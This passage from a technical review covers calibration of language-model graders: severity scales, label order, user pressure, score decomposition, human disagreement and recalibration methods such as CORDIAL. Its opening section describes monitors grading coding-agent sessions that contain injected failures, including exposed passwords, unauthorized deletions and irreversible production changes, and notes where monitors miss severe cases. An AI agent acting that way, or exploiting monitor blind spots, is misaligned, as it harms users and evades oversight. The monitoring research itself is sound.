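Severity grades vary between models in a similar way. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as judges on 2,904 sessions of AI agents writing software. A language model had inserted a failure into each session, such as an exposed password or a deletion the user had not authorized. The judges graded the sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high grades, and the Claude models gave lower ones.

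In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug ran a full production pipeline and made data changes that were hard to reverse. The reference grade was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the session a 2, Claude Opus 4.8 a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7. In another session, an agent saved a website token that is public by design. The reference grade was 2, but Opus 4.8 gave it a 3, GPT-5.5 a 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano an 8. If a grade of 7 triggered an alert, GPT-5.5 would have caught the serious case but also raised a false alarm, while Opus 4.8 would have missed the serious case and raised no false alarm.

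GPT-5.5 was one level below the reference in the first case and five levels above it in the second, so adding a constant to its grades wouldn't correct both. Apollo Research also notes that a model can overrate mild failures and underrate severe ones. We should be as cautious about that pattern as about the clock grades, because even a reliable grader shows it when we group the sessions by reference grade.

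Opus 4.8 had the highest Spearman correlation with the reference grades, at 0.90. GPT-5.5 had the lowest mean absolute error, also 0.90, and Opus 4.8's was slightly higher. The best choice therefore depends on whether the grades will be used to rank sessions or to trigger alerts at a fixed grade. Letting the models reason before answering improved the smaller ones but made little difference to the strongest, perhaps because every model already had to write a structured justification.

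Averaging grades from different developers' models worked better than running one model several times, because repeated runs share the model's bias. Models from the same family also tend to make the same errors. If two judges' errors have the same variance and a correlation of r, averaging their grades leaves (1 + r)/2 of that variance. The highest correlation Apollo found between two Claude models was 0.78. At that correlation, averaging would leave 89 percent of the variance, compared with 50 percent if the errors were independent.

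The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had a correlation of 0.91 with the reference grades and an MAE of 0.85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the MAE to 0.82, even though Apollo advises against using that model alone. Apollo chose and scored these combinations on the same sessions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

The study's main weakness is that language models also produced the reference grades. Several models graded and reviewed each session in stages, knowing which failure it contained, and Apollo's staff agreed with the result in 99 of 100 cases they checked. A judge that shares the biases of those models will still appear more accurate than it is. Only 45 sessions had a reference grade of 10, so the study provides little evidence about catastrophic failures.

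The choice of model may affect scores more than instructions to be strict. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four open models score AI-written treatment recommendations for diabetes from 0 to 100. Gemma-4's scores averaged 13 points higher than Qwen-3.5's. Telling a model to be strict instead of lenient lowered its scores by only about 2 points. The study had no human scores for the recommendations, so it can't show which model was more accurate.

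Baek and colleagues also compared scoring with and without a detailed rubric for each patient. Without one, the average score on each of the seven questions was between 74 and 78. With one, the averages ranged from 27 to 66. The score gap between recommendations written with and without reference documents also grew, by a factor of 1.8 to 5.1. Part of that increase is only a change of scale, because scores overall were 1.7 to 3.7 times as spread out.

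Scores in the 70s are well above the middle of the scale, so grades don't always bunch near the centre. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found a similar pattern with answers to general prompts. On a ten-point scale, the better of two answers often got more than 8, and the worse one got only slightly less. Where grades bunch seems to depend on the task, the rubric and the model.

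### Longer scales and reversed labels

The format of the scale can change the grades given to the same items. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models and 12 graduate students score 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is shifted or ordered differently.

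| Scale | Models with people | Among people | Among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0-to-5 scale gives the best agreement between models and people, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. The best scale was 0-to-10 for chatbot answers and 0-to-100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and each task had only 25 items.

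The low figure for the 0-to-10 scale may also come from the human scores. Agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, while agreement among the six female students hardly changed. The models agreed with each other slightly better on the 0-to-10 scale than on the other two. All three scales allowed fractions, so the study compared ranges of numbers and did not test the effect of having more grades.

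Changing the length of the scale affected some tasks much more than others. After conversion to a common range, the same model's scores on the three scales had an average agreement of about 0.94 when it judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 0.74 when it judged chatbot answers. A threshold of 4 out of 5 therefore can't simply be converted to 8 out of 10.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested whether reversing the numbers on a scale affects how models grade. Ten models graded the sentiment of 200 sentences from film reviews, first with 1 as "very negative" and 5 as "very positive", then with the numbers reversed, including those in the prompt's 25 graded examples. The meaning of each grade should have stayed the same, but it changed for 8.5 to 19.5 percent of them, even with randomness switched off.

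Part of this could be random variation between runs. With randomness switched on, two runs of the same prompt gave different grades for up to 16 percent of the sentences, depending on the model. For six of the ten models, reversing the numbers changed clearly more grades than repeating the prompt did. Moving the examples to a different place in the prompt often had a larger effect, and changed 61.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades. A grader's calibration therefore depends on both the model and the exact prompt, and a change to either calls for a new check.

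Wang and colleagues also found that using fewer grades made a small model, Qwen3-8B, more accurate and more stable. Its accuracy rose by 25 points with three grades instead of five, and by 44 points with two. Much of a gain like this can come from the task being easier. If we merge "none" with "minor" and "serious" with "critical" in the example, the accuracy of A, B and C rises from 0.50 to 0.78, although their forecasts haven't changed. Merging grades after the fact can't add resolution, and it hides which incidents are critical.

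### Confidence labels for climate claims

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* tested 19 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments. The assessments' authors had labelled their confidence in each claim "very high", "high", "medium" or "low", and the models had to predict the label. The study read each model's probabilities for the four labels from the answer tokens and scored them with the ranked probability score (RPS).

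The models saw each claim alone or with up to three kinds of supporting text: a summary of the evidence, a list of research gaps, and the authors' explanation of their confidence. In some versions, a user also argued for a wrong label by stating a personal belief, expressing doubt about the answer, or citing other researchers. The user always argued for the end of the scale farther from the correct label, which was "low" for claims labelled "very high" or "high" and "very high" for the rest.

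The study compares the results with each model's own performance on the bare claims. It doesn't include a baseline that uses only the label frequencies, but we can calculate one from the counts: 172 "very high", 415 "high", 170 "medium" and 13 "low".

| Forecast for every claim | Accuracy | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| The base rates | 0.539 | 0.371 |
| Certain of "high" | 0.539 | 0.478 |
| Certain of the user's wrong label | 0 | 2.240 |

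Always answering "high" would have scored 53.9 percent on the bare claims, slightly more than the 52.9 percent scored by Mistral-7B, which the study describes as competitive. Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2 percent both without pressure and when the user cited other researchers. This may not show resistance to pressure, because a model that almost always answered "high" would get about the same result.

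Other models changed their answers a lot. When the user cited other researchers, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the bare claims fell to 4.3 percent. With all the supporting text, which included the authors' explanation of their confidence, it recovered to only 58.6 percent. Always answering "high" would have scored less than five points lower. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 49.6 percent under the same conditions.

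The study shows its RPS values only in charts. For some models, its text gives accuracies and the average variance of their distributions (with labels numbered from 0 to 3), and these figures are enough to compare a few models with the base rates. Gemma-3-4B had an accuracy of 0 on the bare claims when the user cited other researchers, and its variance was never above 0.092. Because its distributions were so narrow and its most probable label was always wrong, its average RPS must have been at least 0.72, nearly twice the base-rate forecast's 0.371.

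The variances also show that Qwen2.5-32B was overconfident. The base-rate forecast has a variance of 0.51. Mistral-7B's was 0.52 to 0.56, so its probabilities were about as spread out as those of a forecaster with no information about individual claims. Qwen2.5-32B's was only 0.07 to 0.09. The chance that a reliable grader's top label is wrong can't be more than twice its variance, so a reliable grader with a variance of 0.093 would be wrong on at most 19 percent of the claims. When the user cited other researchers, Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 64 percent of the bare claims, and on 33.5 percent even with all the supporting text.

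The effect of pressure on the total RPS could come from worse reliability, lower resolution or both, and the study doesn't separate them. Its design would also make the resolution misleading. The user's label depends on the correct one, so "low" from the user means that the answer is "very high" or "high". A model that always copied the user would have a terrible RPS of 2.240, but splitting it gives

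2.240 = 0.371 (uncertainty) − 0.198 (resolution) + 2.067 (reliability)

The resolution is more than half of the uncertainty, although the model would have no information about the climate. Measuring how pressure affects resolution would require the user to choose labels without regard to the correct answer.

### Who has used the decomposition

No published study appears to have split a language model grader's scores on an ordered rubric into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Researchers have split language models' Brier scores this way, but on questions with two outcomes.

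*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms for a Claude Opus model's forecasts on prediction markets. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses these terms to explain why an agent does better or worse than the market. The agent and the market forecast the same events, so the uncertainty term cancels, and the agent's advantage is its gain in resolution plus its improvement in reliability. The same subtraction would work for two graders scoring the same incidents.

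*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the split to models' confidence in their own answers. It compared stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, and a signal from inside the model. The expected calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, though each was measured on a somewhat different set of questions. But agreement between repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, a difference that calibration error alone would not have shown.

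*Beyond Confidence* (2026) comes closer to rubric grades because it uses models' ratings of their own confidence, ability and effort on a task. It rescales each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and compares that number with whether the answer was correct. This treats the rating as a probability, so the reliability term partly measures whether the rescaling was sensible. Resolution is less affected because it depends only on how often answers with the same rating were correct.

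*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) compares ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty when it grades student work. It accounts for the scale's order by testing whether larger errors tend to come with higher uncertainty. This helps decide which grades a teacher should check first. But like AUROC, the measure depends only on the ranking, so it can't show whether a grader's probabilities are reliable.

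## What if human graders disagree about the right grade?

We took the panel's grades for the 100 incidents as correct. Suppose that, on one incident, six of ten reviewers chose "serious" and four chose "critical". Whether 0.60 is a good probability for "serious" depends on what the grader is supposed to predict.

### Four possible targets

The grader could predict the grade that one more reviewer would give, a panel's majority grade, the share of a panel that chooses each grade, or an expert's ruling. If the ten reviewers are typical, one more reviewer would choose "serious" with probability 0.60. The majority grade is easier to predict, especially if the panel is large.

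| Target | Probability of "serious" |
|---|---|
| One more reviewer | 0.60 |
| Majority of 3 reviewers | 0.65 |
| Majority of 11 reviewers | 0.75 |
| Majority of 101 reviewers | 0.98 |

If a grader gives "serious" a probability of 0.60 for every incident of this kind, that probability is perfectly reliable for a single reviewer's grade but far too low for the majority grade of a large panel. We can't infer from the split what an expert would decide. If the expert always chose the higher grade when in doubt, the ruling on such incidents would never be "serious", and 0.60 would be far too high.

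The right target depends on who will make the decision. A company that sends each incident to whichever reviewer is free needs forecasts of a single reviewer's grade. If a committee votes, the target is the majority grade, and if a head of safety decides, it is that person's grade. A team that wants to know how contested an incident is can use the share of reviewers who choose each grade. Apollo Research's study of coding sessions had a different target because language models produced its reference grades.

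### The lowest score a grader can expect

Suppose we pick one reviewer at random and use that person's grade as the reference. Let Qₖ be the share of reviewers who chose grade k or lower, and Fₖ the grader's cumulative probability. The algebra that showed why honest probabilities score best then gives the expected ranked probability score (RPS):

expected RPS = Σₖ (Fₖ − Qₖ)² + Σₖ Qₖ(1 − Qₖ)

Only the first sum depends on the grader, so the second is a floor that no grader can beat. If reviewers are evenly split between two adjacent grades, Q is 0.5 at one threshold and 0 or 1 at the others, so the floor is 0.25. If they are evenly split between "none" and "critical", the floor is 0.75.

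Two ratings per item are enough to estimate the average floor. The chance that two randomly chosen reviewers grade an item on opposite sides of threshold k is 2Qₖ(1 − Qₖ). Summing this over all thresholds gives the average number of levels between their grades, and the floor is half that number.

The floor also limits the skill score. Suppose each of the 100 incidents got its reference grade from one reviewer, and reviewers would split evenly between two adjacent grades on half of the incidents. The average floor would be 0.125. The base-rate forecast's score equals the uncertainty term, 0.540, so the highest possible skill would be 1 − 0.125/0.540 = 0.77. Grader A's resolution of 0.135 would be about a third of the highest possible resolution, 0.540 − 0.125 = 0.415.

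Scoring the grader against the shares themselves removes the floor and leaves only Σ(Fₖ − Qₖ)². However, a small panel gives only a rough estimate of the shares among all possible reviewers. With m reviewers, a grader whose probabilities matched the true shares would have an expected score of the floor divided by m. With five reviewers and true shares split evenly between two adjacent grades, that score is 0.05.

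### Why majority labels reward certainty

Many datasets keep only the majority grade. The table shows how this affects two forecasts for the incident with the 6–4 split.

| Forecast | RPS against the majority grade | Expected RPS against a random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 "serious", 0.40 "critical" | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Certain of "serious" | 0 | 0.40 |

The forecast that reports the split better predicts a reviewer's grade, but the certain forecast gets a perfect score against the majority grade. RPS works as intended in both columns, because the better prediction of each target gets the better score. Problems arise when a team selects or trains a grader on majority grades and then reads its probabilities as the chance that a reviewer would agree.

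The majority grade from a small panel can also depend on luck. If 60 percent of all reviewers would choose "serious" and the rest "critical", a majority of five randomly chosen reviewers will choose "critical" 32 percent of the time. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged the logical relationship between the two sentences in each item. Among the items selected for ChaosNLI, the majority of the 100 differed from the original majority label for 25 percent of items from one source dataset and 32 percent from another.

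Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, tried to measure how much false certainty comes from using single labels. Dogah adjusted the probabilities of small image and text models with one number, the temperature, which spreads them more evenly as it rises. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the temperature was higher when fitted to the share of people who chose each label than when fitted to single labels, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48. Using the higher temperature improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003 for images, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for text.

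The text results probably overstate the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels on a separate validation set and the other to human shares on half of the ambiguous ChaosNLI items, then tested both on the other half. In five of the six text cases, the human-share temperature had the lower expected calibration error even against single labels, where the single-label temperature should have had the advantage. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from fitting the temperatures on different items.

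### Training on individual ratings

A grader can learn about disagreement if its training data keep every rating. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some judges on the most frequent human label and others mainly on the full distribution of labels. The judges trained mainly on distributions matched the human distributions better and also predicted the most frequent label more accurately. Because a few raters give only a rough estimate of the distribution, the training also used distributions close to the observed one that the judges fit worst.

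Lyu and colleagues left the judge's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that adjusts its activations at one layer. On ordered scales, they minimized the average RPS against each individual rating. This pushes the forecast towards the share of human graders who chose each grade, because disagreement among the graders adds the same amount to the average score whatever the judge predicts.

They tested the method on 14 benchmarks, 11 of them with ordered grades, and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's distribution and the human one. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.83. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was

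- 0.565 for the unmodified judge
- 0.377 for the best method that only adjusts the output probabilities
- 0.352 for the add-on
- 0.338 for their version of Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning, which trains about 88 times as many parameters.

Even a perfect judge wouldn't reach 0 on such a measure. If three people rate an item on which reviewers in general are evenly split between two grades, a judge that gives each grade a 50% probability will still have an average distance of about 0.21 from the three ratings.

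The add-on also raised the average rank correlation with the mean human score from 0.449 to 0.579, so it probably did more than make the judge less certain. Training it with the log score instead of RPS worsened the distance on the ordered benchmarks from 0.370 to 0.389. It changed the RPS on individual ratings by only about 0.002, so the choice of score hardly mattered for predicting one more rater. The method requires human ratings for each criterion and access to the model's activations, and in early tests it transferred poorly from one benchmark to another.

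### When a reviewer would accept several grades

So far, we have assumed that each reviewer has one grade in mind. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating indeterminacy, where a reviewer finds more than one answer defensible. Most rating tasks still require reviewers to choose one.

Suppose 40 percent of raters label a comment "toxic". Perhaps those 40 percent find it clearly toxic and the rest find it clearly harmless. Or perhaps all of them find both labels defensible, and 40 percent happened to choose "toxic". Both cases produce the same labels, but the share of raters who would accept "toxic" is 40 percent in the first and 100 percent in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that these shares can't be determined from single choices unless raters are told how to answer when several options fit, for example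 by choosing "maybe".

Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of choosing only one. To see whether this changes which judge a team would select, they tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They selected judges by different agreement metrics, then checked how well those judges performed on practical tasks, such as matching people's decisions about which content to block. They report that judges selected with single-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected with their method.

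An earlier version of the paper tested eight models, and their rankings on toxicity depended on how human answers were counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's single choices, and Mistral Small came second to last. When every acceptable answer counted, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

These figures depend on how Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other answers the human raters would have accepted, since the existing datasets recorded only single choices. They assumed that a fixed share of the raters who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and varied this share over the range they had estimated for language models. When the share was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the judge's distribution of single choices with the human distribution selected nearly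 as good a judge. The experiments show that the problem can be large, but not how large it is with real raters.

Teams that already have single-choice data may not need to collect all their ratings again. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how raters turn several acceptable answers into one choice, and the judges selected using that estimate were almost as good.

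The same issue arises with severity. If three of the six reviewers who chose "serious" would also have accepted "critical", then seven of the ten accept "critical". A team that escalates whenever most reviewers would accept the top grade should escalate this incident, even though only four chose it. The shares of reviewers who accept each grade can add up to more than one, so they don't form a predictive distribution and RPS doesn't apply to them. We can still check each share separately with the Brier score.

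Forced choices can also depend on irrelevant details, such as which option comes first. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) took 336 pairs of translations that people had rated as ties and showed each pair to Gemini 2.5 Flash in both orders. When the model had to pick a winner, it chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. When it could also declare a tie, the gap shrank to 220 choices for the first and 199 for the second.

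### Turning repeated votes into probabilities

A judge's answers can also vary when it compares the same responses more than once. Dadkhahi and colleagues ran judges several times on each pair of responses and counted the votes for A, for B and for a tie. A majority vote gives the same result whether the split is 5–4 or 9–0. The counts also depend on the wording of the prompt. With three similar prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared a tie in 12, 21 and 38 percent of cases.

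Their method learns from labelled pairs what the counts mean. It treats "B is better", "tie" and "A is better" as an ordered scale and sets

P(A) = eᵘ / Z, P(B) = e⁻ᵘ / Z, P(tie) = eᵛ / Z, with Z = eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ + eᵛ

Here u depends on the margin between the votes for A and B, and v depends on the share of ties. The method fits its three parameters by minimizing RPS on 5 percent of the items, usually 50 to 100 pairs. It then reports the median of the fitted distribution, because the study's metric for the verdicts is mean absolute error (MAE).

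The table compares its MAE with that of majority voting for Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the eight tasks.

| Task | Majority, 4 runs | Majority, 12 runs | Fitted, 4 runs | Fitted, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.588 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| Safety | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.285 |

On factual accuracy and safety, more runs made majority voting worse. Extra votes make the majority more likely to match the judge's most likely answer, which may be wrong. The fitted method can correct for some patterns, for example by learning that a narrow win usually means a tie. Part of its advantage comes from labels that majority voting didn't use. The study reports the error and accuracy of the final verdicts but no RPS on new items, so we don't know how well calibrated the fitted probabilities are.

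On Chinese–English translations, the fitted judge with 12 runs beat seven of eight human raters at matching the majority verdict of the other raters. Dadkhahi and colleagues describe this as approaching "super-human" evaluation quality, but the judge was fitted to majority verdicts, while the raters gave their own opinions. On the incident with the 6–4 split, a random reviewer matches the "serious" majority 60 percent of the time. A grader that predicts the majority always matches it, but may not understand the incident any better than the reviewer does.

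Using many models instead of many runs doesn't replace a human panel either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label items from three ChaosNLI tasks, then compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of J/m, where J is the floor for unordered labels. On the three tasks, the 32 models had the same error as samples of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. Because the models share many errors, adding more similar models would raise these figures to at most about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

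A small panel can work better with some less accurate models than with only the most accurate ones. In panels of five or seven, replacing up to two of the top models with less accurate ones brought the panel closer to the human shares in all eight cases tested. It also made the majority vote slightly more accurate, because the top models made largely the same mistakes.

### What votes can reveal without labels

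Even an unlimited number of votes may not show which of two systems is better. Suppose a judge grades many answers from chatbots X and Y, nobody has labelled any of them, and the judge's error rates are the same for both chatbots. If the only grades are "bad" and "good", then

observed share of "good" = f + (h − f) × true share of "good"

where h is the probability that the judge calls a good answer "good", and f the probability that it calls a bad answer "good". If h is larger than f, the chatbot with the higher observed share also has the higher true share. With enough answers, even a weak judge ranks the two correctly.

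This guarantee does not hold with three grades. The possible distributions over K grades form a simplex, which is a line segment for two grades and a triangle for three. A judge's errors can squeeze points on the segment together without changing their order, but they can distort the triangle in different directions, and the ranking depends on which distortion occurred.

Suppose the judge gives a grade of 1 to 30 percent of X's answers, 2 to 40 percent and 3 to 30 percent. For Y's answers, the percentages are 15, 70 and 15. Both average grades are 2. The table shows the true averages under two explanations that fit these grades exactly.

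| The judge's only error | X's true average | Y's true average |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a 2 to 40 percent of true 3s | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Gives a 2 to 40 percent of true 1s | 1.80 | 1.90 |

X is better under one explanation and Y is better under the other. More unlabelled answers can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same grades. A few labelled answers could, by showing which error the judge makes. Having several judges grade the same answers can also help if their errors are independent, but language models' errors often aren't.

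### Is disagreement just error?

The chatbot example assumes that every answer has a true grade. If human raters disagree only because they make random errors in judging that grade, it makes sense to average their grades. This view is sometimes right. For example, a reviewer who overlooks the sentence that reports a death has made a mistake, and a language model grader shouldn't learn to imitate it.

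In their study of grading scales, Li and colleagues averaged the scores of 12 human raters to reduce individual variation. The human agreement of 0.957 on the 0-to-5 scale measures how consistent that average is. For a single rater, the standard formula gives only about 0.65, so roughly a third of the variance in individual ratings did not come from differences between the items. Like the Rasch models, their statistical model separates the effect of the item from the rater's strictness. The remaining variation includes careless mistakes and any settled view the rater has about that particular item. Averaging hides disputes between raters, because five grades of 1 and five grades of 5 have the same average as ten grades of 3.

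Some disagreements remain even when reviewers read carefully. If a severity rubric doesn't say how to treat leaked medical records, two reviewers may interpret "serious" differently. Others may agree on what the rubric means but disagree about how much a loss of privacy matters compared with a minor injury. Adding reviewers gives a more precise estimate of how opinions are divided but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

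Asking the same people to grade the same items again would separate passing mistakes from stable disagreement. Let Qⱼₖ be the probability that reviewer j gives an incident grade k or lower on any one occasion. The law of total variance splits the floor at each threshold into two parts:

Qₖ(1 − Qₖ) = average of Qⱼₖ(1 − Qⱼₖ) + variance of Qⱼₖ between reviewers

The average on the right measures how inconsistent individual reviewers are, and the variance measures how much they differ from one another. As before, we can estimate both from distances. Suppose that, on average, two reviewers differ by 0.5 levels and two ratings by the same reviewer differ by 0.2. The floor is then 0.25, with 0.10 from inconsistency and 0.15 from stable disagreement.

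The second rating has to come late enough that reviewers don't remember the first, and they mustn't discuss the items in between. The three ratings that each person gave in the grading-scale study can't be used for this, because the change of scale could also have affected the ratings.

Reviewers may keep disagreeing because the rubric is unclear or because their values differ. Repeated ratings can't distinguish these causes, but asking reviewers to mark every grade they find defensible would give a clue. If most mark both "serious" and "critical", the rubric probably leaves the choice open, and a clearer definition may help. If each reviewer accepts only one grade and they still disagree after the definition is clarified, differing values are a more likely explanation.

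## Can a miscalibrated grader be corrected afterwards?

Grader B sorts the incidents as well as A, but its probabilities are poorly calibrated. If we replace each of B's distributions with the observed shares of grades among the incidents that received it, B's forecasts become identical to A's, and its ranked probability score (RPS) falls from 0.514 to 0.405. This method, called recalibration, fits a map from the grader's output to better probabilities and leaves the model unchanged.

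### What a map can change

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, under any proper score, no remapping of a grader's forecasts scores better on average than replacing each forecast with the outcome frequencies observed when the grader gave it. Recalibration can therefore improve B's average score by at most 0.109, its reliability term.

A one-to-one map doesn't change resolution, because every incident stays in the same group. A map that merges forecasts can lower resolution but can't raise it, as Bröcker's result on sufficiency implies. If we replaced both of B's distributions with the base rates, B would become D. Its reliability would be perfect, but its RPS would be 0.540, worse than before the correction.

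Raising resolution requires information that the forecasts don't contain. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, had a language model score how relevant documents were to search queries. The scores ranked the documents within each query, but scores from different queries had no common scale. The model also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, and its answers determined how to shift and stretch each query's scores. Across all queries, the rank correlation with human grades rose from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83, depending on the test collection. Applying a single increasing map to all the scores would have kept the documents in the same order and left that correlation unchanged. *Who Judges the Judge?* also adds information, by using features of each text to predict which judges to trust.

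### Why one temperature is not enough

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to 1. With T above 1, it makes an overconfident grader less certain, but it never changes which grade is most likely.

Suppose a judge of answer quality consistently grades one level too high. It gives the probabilities (0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.90, 0.02) to answers whose reference grade is 3. A temperature of 2 changes these probabilities to about (0.06, 0.09, 0.14, 0.61, 0.09), and higher temperatures bring all five closer to 0.20. The best temperature, around 8, lowers the RPS from 0.85 to 0.39. Moving each original probability down one level instead lowers it to less than 0.01.

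Another common correction takes a weighted average of the judge's forecast and the base rates. This doesn't help either, because the corrected probability of grade 3 lies between the judge's 0.05 and the base rate of grade 3. Wang and colleagues point out that if the judge is completely certain of the wrong grade, the correct grade gets no more probability than if we ignored the judge.

### CORDIAL's five parameters

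Wang and colleagues designed their method, CORDIAL, for errors with a direction. It numbers the grades from 0 to K − 1 and corrects a forecast in four steps.

1. Soften the model's probabilities with a temperature τ, which gives a distribution q.
2. Move each grade y to a new position, s·y + d. The offset d shifts the whole scale, and the gain s stretches it (above 1) or contracts it (below 1).
3. Spread the probability around each new position c with a bell-shaped profile, G(z | c) ∝ exp(−κ(z − c)²). The concentration κ sets how narrow the profile is. With κ = 1 on a five-grade scale, a profile centred on the middle grade gives it 0.56, its neighbours 0.21 each and the end grades 0.01 each.
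4. Give the result a weight ρ, the strength, and the base rates π the remaining 1 − ρ.

The method has two forms, where m is the mean of q:

mixture form: p(z) = ρ Σ q(y) G(z | s·y + d) + (1 − ρ) π(z), summed over y

location form: p(z) = ρ G(z | s·m + d) + (1 − ρ) π(z)

If the model splits its probability evenly between one star and five stars, the mixture form keeps both peaks, while the location form puts a single peak at three stars. The location form suits reference grades that are rounded averages of several ratings. For the generous judge above, an offset of −1 accounts for most of the correction.

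Both forms of the correction preserve the order of forecasts. One forecast is lower than another if its cumulative probability is at least as high at every threshold, and Wang and colleagues prove in three steps that this remains true after correction. First, moving the centre of the profile up raises the odds of every grade against the one below it, so the cumulative probabilities fall. Second, the gain is positive, so higher grades have higher centres. In the mixture form, a higher forecast puts more weight on those grades, and in the location form it has a higher mean, so in both forms its corrected cumulative probabilities are lower at every threshold. Third, mixing both forecasts with the same base rates keeps them in order.

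The proof doesn't cover the whole method. To reduce the error from having few labels, CORDIAL averages its predictions over 300 plausible sets of parameter values. It then combines both forms with three standard calibrators, including vector scaling, which gives each grade its own scale factor and offset. With 20 labels, vector scaling alone clearly reversed the order of some adjacent grades in 45 to 80 percent of fits, depending on the dataset, while the full CORDIAL method did so in at most 10 percent.

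### Results with 20 labels

Wang and colleagues tested CORDIAL with four language models on the Amazon reviews and video segments mentioned in the first section. The reviews cover three product categories, and the video segments come from the CMU-MOSEI dataset, which has seven levels of sentiment. The models gave the grade they rated most likely an average probability above 0.9, but that grade was often wrong. The main 7B model also tended to give star ratings that were too low and sentiment grades that were too far from neutral.

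The table shows the main model's log score on new items (natural logarithms, lower is better). The first row is for a forecaster that gives every grade the same probability.

| Method | Labels | Music | Beauty | Software | Video segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.946 |
| Uncorrected model | 0 | 1.339 | 2.052 | 2.093 | 5.806 |
| Temperature scaling | 20 | 0.693 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 1.682 |
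| Dirichlet calibration | 20 | 0.982 | 1.181 | 1.308 | 2.020 |
| Logit stack | 20 | 0.519 | 0.654 | 0.742 | 1.383 |
| CORDIAL | 20 | 0.473 | 0.596 | 0.718 | 1.330 |
| Temperature scaling | 200 | 0.544 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 1.662 |
| CORDIAL | 200 | 0.420 | 0.541 | 0.663 | 1.172 |

On three of the four datasets, the uncorrected probabilities were worse than giving every grade the same probability. Temperature scaling alone achieved 75 to 95 percent of the improvement that CORDIAL made with 20 labels, so most of the error came from overconfidence. But on those three datasets, ten times as many labels improved temperature scaling by no more than 0.03, because it can't correct a tendency to grade too high or too low.

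The strongest competing method was the logit stack, which combines the same three standard calibrators without CORDIAL's own two forms. With 20 labels, CORDIAL's RPS was 0.008 to 0.017 lower than the stack's, and its accuracy was the same. Wang and colleagues report RPS only as differences, so we can't convert the gain into a skill score. CORDIAL had the best log score of nine methods in 76 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and label count (5 to 100). The tests used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which are now old. The method also requires the models' token scores.

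Putting the same labelled items in the 7B model's prompt as examples gave similar accuracy, but the log score was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high (higher is worse). Examples in a prompt can therefore improve the grades while leaving the probabilities unreliable.

Methods with more freedom win once there are enough labels. Dirichlet calibration lets the new probability of each grade depend on the old probabilities of all grades, which takes K(K + 1) parameters, or 30 for five grades. It first clearly beat CORDIAL at 1,000 labels for music, 500 for beauty products and software, and 2,000 for the video segments. Wang and colleagues explain the order of magnitude with a simple rule. Each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log score with n labels, so a method with fewer parameters should win while

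n < (difference in number of parameters) / (2 × gap)

where the gap is how much better the freer method is with unlimited labels. For music the gap was about 0.018, which gives 25/0.036, or roughly 700 labels. The rule was within a factor of two on all four datasets, but the gaps came from the same experiments, so this was not a prediction made in advance.

### Matching the overall distribution

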